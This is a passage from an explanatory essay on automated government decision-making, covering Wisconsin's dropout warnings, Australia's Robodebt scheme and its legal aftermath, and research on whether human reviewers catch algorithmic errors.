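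The model's assumption of constant risk does not fit Wisconsin very well. About 6,000 students a year drop out of the state's public schools, mostly in the last two grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Few students would therefore drop out during a wait from eighth grade to ninth, although those who were falling behind would have less time to catch up. There is no reason to wait with a school-based list, because the information it uses is available when a child first enrols.

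### Whether to blame the follow-up

A defender of the system could reply that if a counsellor with hundreds of students gets an accurate list but no money for tutors, the fault is in funding or follow-up, not the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues think a lack of guidance and resources may be part of why the system changed little.

Montana offers some support for this reply. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, found that graduation improved in schools that used the state's warnings intensively, compared with schools that did not use them. In a survey answered by 23% of invited staff, many schools reported intervening with flagged students less than half the time. But schools chose whether to join. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between schools, but if a new principal introduced the warnings along with other improvements,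 it could not separate their effects. Clausen also works for the state office that built the system.

The reply explains why a good prediction might have had no effect, but it does not show that individual prediction was worth paying for. Defenders of individual prediction would need evidence that a well-funded school does better with individual scores than with a list of struggling schools, or with what its teachers already know. Wisconsin's small rural districts, where teachers tend to know their students personally, used the system less than large districts did.

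Schools could settle part of this question by logging the help each student received. Researchers could then check whether students just below the cutoff got more help than students just above it. If they did not, the warnings were not changing what staff did.

A trial could settle the rest. The state would draw up one list of students from individual scores and another from school-level facts, then fund mentors for a random half of each list. If mentoring worked much better on the individual list, the defenders would be right that the predictions were valuable and the follow-up was missing. Similar gains on both lists would mean the schools had mainly lacked money for help, and no gain on either would mean the help itself was weak. By a standard calculation, the state would need about 1,250 students with mentors and 1,250 without to reliably detect a rise in graduation from 70% to 75% on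 one list. Comparing the gains on the two lists would take several times as many students, but Wisconsin labels about 7,000 in every year group high-risk.

The state ended the warnings before anyone ran such a trial. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet schools' current needs. On-time graduation reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That does not show the warnings were useless, because many other things affect graduation. The department withdrew the warnings from every district on the same day. If it had first withdrawn them from a random half of districts, it could have compared the two halves.

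## Australia's automated welfare debts: how a government came to rely on matched data

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to demand that people repay welfare benefits, through a system it had built that Australians came to call Robodebt. Unlike the warnings that school staff in Wisconsin could ignore, Robodebt's conclusions took effect unless the person concerned could disprove them. The government later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on the system's main calculation, and it cancelled or refunded them.

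Much of what is known comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Catherine Holmes led it and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of her findings.

### From a tax record to a debt

The system worked in five steps:

1. The tax office supplied the amount that each employer reported paying a person in a financial year, with the period of employment. Employers did not have to give exact dates, so the period was often the whole year.
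2. Software compared that amount with the income the person had declared to Human Services while on benefits.
3. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter directing the person to go online and explain the difference.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software divided the figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Officials called this income averaging.
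5. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the software treated the difference as an overpayment. The department demanded the total and could add a 10% penalty.

The department deducted the money from people's current benefits, took it from their tax refunds or sent debt collectors after them.

The system applied a rule that officials had written themselves. It used no machine learning, had no training data and predicted nothing. But its decisions were automated, and officials acted on them because they trusted a large set of records.

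The mistake was in the fourth step. Australian law based these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who earned nothing one fortnight would get help then.

Suppose, in a simplified and imaginary example, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Tess works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claiming no benefit. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this, and receives A$500 each time. Over the year she has earned A$26,000 and owes the government nothing.

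Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year. Divided among 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she had no pay. With an income of A$1,000, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The software therefore calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. With the penalty, the department demands A$6,435.

### Why more tax records could not have helped

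Every figure the department held about Tess was correct. Suppose that Owen earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year. In 13 fortnights he reported no earnings and collected A$500 each time, and in the other 13 he claimed nothing. Owen really was overpaid, by A$5,850, but his tax and benefit records are identical to Tess's. No rule that uses only those two records can tell them apart, whether officials write it or software learns it from millions of cases.

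If y₁ to y₂₆ are a person's earnings in each fortnight, the tax office knows only the total,

T = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₂₆,

and countless patterns of earnings produce the same T. The two records are therefore not sufficient in the sense used for the courier, because they fit both Tess and Owen, who call for opposite decisions. Matching another million people would give the department another million totals, each with its own 26 unknown amounts. Tess's payslips would settle her case at once.

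Annual totals suit income tax, which depends on the year's income. They can also help an official decide whose payslips to ask for. Averaging them gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period, but the official needs evidence of that steady pay. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia declared debts invalid where the department had relied only on averaged tax data and had nothing to suggest that the person earned at a constant rate.

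### The savings that depended on removing the checks

Human Services had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it used the mismatches to choose for review the 20,000 or so files most likely to contain a large overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

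The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before. The government expected reviewing them to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or about A$1,270 per mismatch. These reviews were the main part of a package that ministers said would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Savings on that scale depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials designing the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

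The estimate of the savings had the same kind of selection bias as the bank's figure for Dana. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably found most of the overpaid money, so the remaining files were bound to yield less. A mismatch was also only a reason to look further, not proof that anyone owed money.

Recipients now had to disprove debts that officers would previously have had to establish. The department asked people about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although it had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients had moved and never received the letter. Others confirmed online that their employer's annual figure was right, without any warning that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not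 worked.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted Human Services, so officials could have expected most debts to rest on averaging. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Unlike the operators of the vaccine surveys, the department filled in the missing answers itself and billed people on that basis.

The software also made more ordinary errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms. A compliance officer reviewing the output might have noticed either error, but the department had removed most of the reviewers.

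### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, identified the main problem in late 2014, before the system existed. They warned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a briefing to ministers stating that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and the necessary legal changes.

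By 3 March, a draft proposal for cabinet stated that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the government would assess income as before. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the officials had dropped averaging, because the number of reviews was unchanged and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A new law would have had to change retrospectively the terms on which people had received benefits years before, and parliament and the public would have resisted it.

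In September 2016, the department moved from a trial involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister for human services and explained what was wrong with averaging. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Ministers instead responded aggressively in the media and insisted that nothing about the system had changed. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*, a campaign to deter victims from speaking out included giving victims' personal information to journalists.

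The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him, falsely, that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts on the basis of the available information. The arithmetic was correct, but the available information could not show whether there was a debt. He left out the question of whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited his report as proof that it was.

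People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor changed its rule. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case, usually by gathering other evidence, and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people with the same problem could not easily find out that others had won. Correcting single cases may have helped the scheme survive, because the department never had to defend its rule before a higher body.

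In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit the method. The department neither asked the firm to finalise the opinion nor acted on it.

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end her case. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who replied in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady income. The government settled the other case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, about five years after the lawyers' first warning, the minister for government services announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone.

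### How many people and how much money

Published figures for Robodebt differ widely because they measure different things. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) gives the number of members in the later class action. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* takes its figure from coverage of the Royal Commission.

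| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in the original plan, for 2010–13 | Royal Commission |
| About 648,000 people | Members of the class action in 2021 | Williams and colleagues |
| 526,000 people | People told to repay money they did not owe | Eureka Street |
| About 433,000 people, at least A$1.763 billion | Unlawful debts based on averaging | Federal Court of Australia |
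| About 381,000 people, A$751 million | What the government recovered on those debts | Federal Court of Australia |
| About 381,000 people, A$746 million | Refunds | Royal Commission |
| A$1.751 billion | Debts written off | Royal Commission |

The court's figures are the best guide to the unlawful debts, which averaged about A$4,100 a person. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* gives very similar figures, with A$1.73 billion in debts and almost A$752 million in repayments. The class action was larger, probably because it included people whose debts were based on other evidence.

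Refunds and write-offs add up to A$2.5 billion, far more than the government ever demanded. The A$1.751 billion in write-offs presumably includes debts that people had already repaid, so adding the refunds counts those debts twice. On the court's figures, about A$1 billion was still unpaid when the government gave up its claims.

ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* shows that the first settlement included only A$112 million in compensation. The A$1.2 billion total that newspapers often reported also included A$721 million in refunds the government had already announced and A$398 million in debts it agreed to drop.

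The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion by 2026. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that. If the newspaper calculated its total this way, around A$1 billion of the reported cost is money that the government demanded but never received. Eureka Street put the net cost at A$565.2 million in 2023. By either measure, the scheme lost money, although it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

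These sums do not include the harm to people who believed the letters. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after being told they owed debts.

### Compensation and the Royal Commission

Katherine Prygodicz led a class action that began on the day the government gave up averaging. The government had twice pursued her for a debt of more than A$14,000. It settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, without admitting liability. The A$112 million settlement paid interest to some members and covered legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Almost a third of the members got no payment.

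Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" when he approved the settlement in 2021. He thought senior officials and ministers should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the system was unlawful. He wrote that "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission's evidence weakened that conclusion. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. Lawyers for the class then reopened the settlement and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2021 orders and approved a new agreement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth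 of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). He said the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015.

The new agreement is worth A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 people had registered for a share. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case, the compensation averages about A$3,500 each. The agreement also covers, for the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness because a member of the class had died.

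All of this money comes from the Commonwealth, and so from taxpayers. A large payment can compensate people and may make future governments more careful, but the court was not deciding which officials or ministers were at fault.

### Findings against two officials

Holmes had referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission at first declined to investigate. After complaints, its inspector examined that decision and found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, then investigated and heard 39 witnesses in private. She published her findings on 11 March 2026.

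In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Kilgour found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Kilgour found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert of Social Services.

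The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution. Kilgour made her findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not admit key admissions from her hearings. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that anti-corruption bodies can compel witnesses to give incriminating answers, but the law in return bars prosecutors from using them. This helps establish what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone. Withnell and Wilson had both retired, so the main remaining consequence was damage to their reputations.

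Kilgour agreed there had been serious maladministration, which she distinguished from corruption. She blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior to deliver the plan at its predicted cost, and "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that designed it. That branch had not properly involved the department's lawyers.

### How far a minister may rely on advice

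Holmes and Kilgour disagreed about Morrison. Holmes reasoned that Morrison had signed a briefing that said the law would have to change, and five weeks later took to cabinet a proposal that said, without explanation, that it would not. The official handbook made ministers responsible for the accuracy of what they put before cabinet. In Holmes's view, Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed, and because he did not, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled".

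Kilgour separated two kinds of responsibility. By constitutional convention, a minister answers to parliament and cabinet for a department's failures whether or not the minister is at fault. To find corruption, she needed a personal failure of honesty or good faith, and she found none. She gave several reasons:

- Departments often disagreed about a plan at first and settled the matter while drafting it, so a change of position was not suspicious in itself.
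- The heads of both departments had signed off on the final proposal, and ministers treated this as a guarantee that the departments had dealt with the legal questions.
- Other departments, including Finance, had examined the plan and raised no objection.
- It was one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members worked mainly from summaries. Morrison was not a lawyer.

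She also doubted that asking would have made a difference. By then, the key officials at Social Services had accepted Human Services' view that automatic averaging was the same in principle as what compliance officers had long done as a last resort. If Morrison had asked, they would probably have told him that they now understood the plan better, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

Holmes had expected a different answer, that Human Services had dropped averaging. That answer would have been easier to check. Kilgour herself wrote that only automatic averaging could have produced the projected savings, so if the minister had heard that averaging was gone, he could have asked where the A$1.1 billion would now come from. But nobody knows which answer he would have received, and it seems unfair to fault him for not following up on an answer that nobody gave.

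Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result and repeated his sympathy for those affected. He stressed that officials had conceived the scheme, and said history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice that legislation was necessary. He also said the findings showed that his evidence to Holmes about a longstanding practice of averaging was "not untrue". Kilgour did find that the practice had existed, as a last resort after an officer had looked for better information. But Holmes had rejected Morrison's evidence that he was told about the practice before the cabinet committee met, and Kilgour did not decide whether he had been.

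Critics replied that the outcome shows how ministers escape blame. Monash Lens argues that a minister can always say "I was not advised", while senior officials on fixed-term contracts have good reason to tell ministers what they want to hear. Its claim that Morrison "orchestrated the whole scheme" goes beyond the evidence, since Holmes and Kilgour both traced the idea to officials at Human Services, but its broader argument does not depend on that claim. If ministers may rely on officials, and officials are anxious to please ministers, each group can honestly blame the other. In January 2015, before the briefing reached him, Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

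Kilgour's reasoning is convincing on honesty but less so on competence, because Morrison had personally agreed to a plan that included changing the law, and nobody disputes that he never asked what happened to that part. Three months after her findings, Justice Beach described Robodebt as "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight", though he did not single out any minister in that passage. The case is also hard to see as a responsibility gap, because lawyers had identified the fault before the system ran and many people had the authority to stop it afterwards.

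If ministers have too little time to examine what they sign, someone has to check it earlier. Kilgour thought the most effective check would be a written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to any such proposal before cabinet considers it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had similarly recommended that proposals state whether they need a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and state whether the government's own solicitors agree with the advice. Officials told Kilgour in February 2026 that these rules were in force. If they had applied in 2015, the cabinet committee would have received the 2014 advice.

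### The rules Australia proposed in 2026

Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government. Under it, people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. Holmes separately recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. Responding to Kilgour's findings in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said the government had accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

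Progress on a framework for automated decisions has been slow. In July 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the government was still considering one (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more detailed proposal on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), federal agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision and explain the result to the person affected. A human would have to be able to override the output of high-risk systems. The bill would also set up a public register of systems, let the Ombudsman audit them, and generally forbid agencies from automating decisions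 that call for discretion. Private members' bills like this one seldom pass without the government's support.

Some of these rules would probably have helped with Robodebt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and a plain statement that the department had divided a year's pay by 26 would have shown many people immediately what was wrong. The audit power looks weaker, because the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in its first year of full operation and accepted what officials told him. It would work better alongside another of Holmes's recommendations, a legal duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

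The government is restarting another automated system, the "targeted compliance framework", which penalises people on benefits who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the framework's most severe penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to apply social security policy correctly. The employment department says it is making the necessary technical changes and improving staff guidance and training. Welfare advocates object that the department has not shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

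### The dispute over assessing care

A similar argument has begun over the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that giving an algorithm control of people's care and taking humans out of the process will damage lives. The evidence comes from interviews with plan managers, who handle the funding for disabled people. They know the system well, but they could also lose business under the government's changes. In July the responsible minister, Jenny McAllister, accused plan managers of low-quality services and conflicts of interest, and announced plans to replace the open market with a panel of providers chosen by the government. The interviews are a reason to test the new method before relying on it, but they cannot show how often it would be wrong.

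Aged care raises the same issue. Since November 2025, older Australians who need help at home have received one of eight main levels of funding, based on a standard assessment.

Standard assessments can help people with the same needs get the same support, which they may not get if each depends on a different assessor's judgment. But consistency is not enough, since Robodebt's rule also treated Tess and Owen exactly alike. In disability and aged care, a standard assessment has to record the facts that determine how much help someone needs, including unusual ones, such as a condition that changes from week to week.

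Errors in these assessments will be harder to prove than Robodebt's were. Tess could show a tribunal her payslips, and the law specified exactly what they had to be compared with. But no document records how many hours of help a person needs with washing and cooking. Anyone who thinks the software has given them too few hours will need an assessor who can visit them at home and has the authority to change the result.

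## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

An assessor who can change the software's answer can correct its mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Australia's welfare department lost an obvious way to catch errors when it removed most of its reviewers. But for many other predictions, a century of research suggests that experts who trust their own judgment do no better than a simple rule, and often do worse.

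### The case for following the rule

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the conditions of the comparison. The expert and the rule predict something with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Both get the same facts in machine-readable form, and whichever is right more often wins.

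The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners seeking parole in Illinois a point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his rule with two prison psychiatrists. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the rule was right 86% of the time. When they predicted that he would break it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the rule was right 51% of the time. The rule also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

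Later reviews found the same pattern. In a 2000 review of 136 predictions, the rule was clearly more accurate than the experts in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that the way Meehl kept score almost guarantees this result. Among people with identical recorded facts, let q be the share who go on to break parole. Anyone who uses only those facts has to give the whole group the same prediction, p. As in the loan example, the average squared error is a part due to chance plus (p − q)². The best prediction is therefore q, which a count of past cases estimates directly.

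An expert can predict better than the rule by knowing something that is not in the file. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that people notice such facts and rules miss them, but he wanted to count how often experts are right when they call a case an exception.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer who overrules a rule's yes-or-no decisions improves accuracy only when the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules. Suppose a rule decides 800 of 1,000 applications correctly and a reviewer overrules it 150 times. She has some skill, because the rule was wrong in 60 of those cases, or 40%, compared with 20% overall. But she has corrected 60 mistakes and made 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If she had overruled only ten decisions, each on conclusive evidence that the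 rule was wrong, accuracy would have risen to 81%.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult a large language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. These figures do not show whether the doctors distrusted good answers or asked the model poor questions.

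Recht does not conclude that organisations should do without experts. Rules go out of date as populations change, and people who constantly defer to software can lose their skill. Meehl's comparison also doesn't test whether the outcome being predicted is the right one. The hospital risk score might well have predicted next year's costs better than any doctor, but it would still have put the wrong patients first.

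### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first identified it in cockpit crews, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

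| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than no advice did, although right advice helped them a great deal.

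People followed wrong advice much less often in a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was equally likely to be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

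In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but cannot prove it, partly because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

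They also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates people's distrust, because the total number of trials is about what you would expect if the count included people whose first answer already agreed with the AI's and who had no reason to switch.

Improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An organisation that halves its software's error rate therefore can't assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

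### When no single recommendation is a mistake

Recruiters seldom have an answer key to check their choices against. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, and two equally qualified candidates were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial or ethnic group and one from the other.

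For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the software recommended only the White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, based on the behaviour of real language models. The software favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

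All four candidates were qualified, so a reviewer could sensibly use the recommendation to break a tie, and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices. The doctors who used the hospital risk score had the same difficulty. Human review is still the usual safeguard in hiring. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Wilson as saying that in one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

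Participants in these experiments had little at stake, and people may be more careful at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors do not always copy AI advice, but it is not good evidence that they would notice if the advice were wrong.

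### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Wilson's participants followed the software both when it matched common stereotypes and when it went against them. Neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor a test of their unconscious associations helped explain their choices. They seem to have deferred to the software in general, whereas a prejudiced reviewer might accept its advice only when it confirms the prejudice.

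Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence, and they tested for it in the Netherlands, separately from automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

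A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

The two problems need different remedies. Making the system less biased will make decisions less biased if reviewers follow all of its advice. But if they accept only the advice that suits them, even a system that treats both groups equally can produce discrimination, because the reviewers let its harsh errors stand for one group and correct them for the other.

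### Whether claims about training change trust

Organisations often defend a system by saying how much data it learned from, but no participant in these experiments was told how many records the advice was based on. Kahn and colleagues came closest, telling some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others that it was still in training.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard about extensive training and 4.6% when they did not. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser in the experiment were equally likely to be wrong, so participants could learn nothing from the description about the advice they were getting. The cadets were right that testing usually matters, but in this experiment that belief misled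 them.

The wording combined testing with training and gave no numbers, so this result does not show how people respond to the quantity of data. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the stated number of past cases.

### Why a rule requiring review can backfire

Despite these findings, every legal regime relies on human oversight as its safeguard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that this reliance can do harm.

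Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight that such rules require. Police officers have followed wrong advice from algorithms even when their job was to oversee the algorithm and they were free to ignore it. American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but usually for the worse. Green concludes that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies show, before they adopt a system, that its use is appropriate and that the planned human review works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the system.

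Reviewers often cannot easily refuse that blame. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employees usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts such software. Managers then expect them to decide faster, check advice they may only partly understand, and remain responsible for the result. A safety driver who must watch a self-driving car for hours, ready to take over, is in a similar position.

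The best evidence against Green's first step comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied child-abuse hotline staff who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could consider what the caller had told them as well as the score. So people can catch a system's errors in some workplaces, and Green's first step is too strong as a general claim. His conclusion still holds wherever an agency assumes that its reviewers can catch errors and never tests that assumption.

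Taken together, the research supports several conditions for useful review, though not all equally well:

- The reviewer knows something relevant that the software does not. Meehl's broken leg and the hotline both illustrate this.
- The reviewer has time to check, and checking is fairly easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have had the same effect.
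- The reviewer expects to have to justify the decision to someone. Earlier experiments found that this reduces automation bias.
- The reviewer has the authority to change the result. The hotline staff did, but no experiment described above tested authority on its own.
- The organisation records each time a reviewer overrules the software and later counts how often the reviewer was right. This follows from Meehl's argument, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviews help.
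- Someone compares the results for different groups, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot.

Giving reviewers an explanation of the software's answer is a less reliable remedy, because it does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

### The gap in British law

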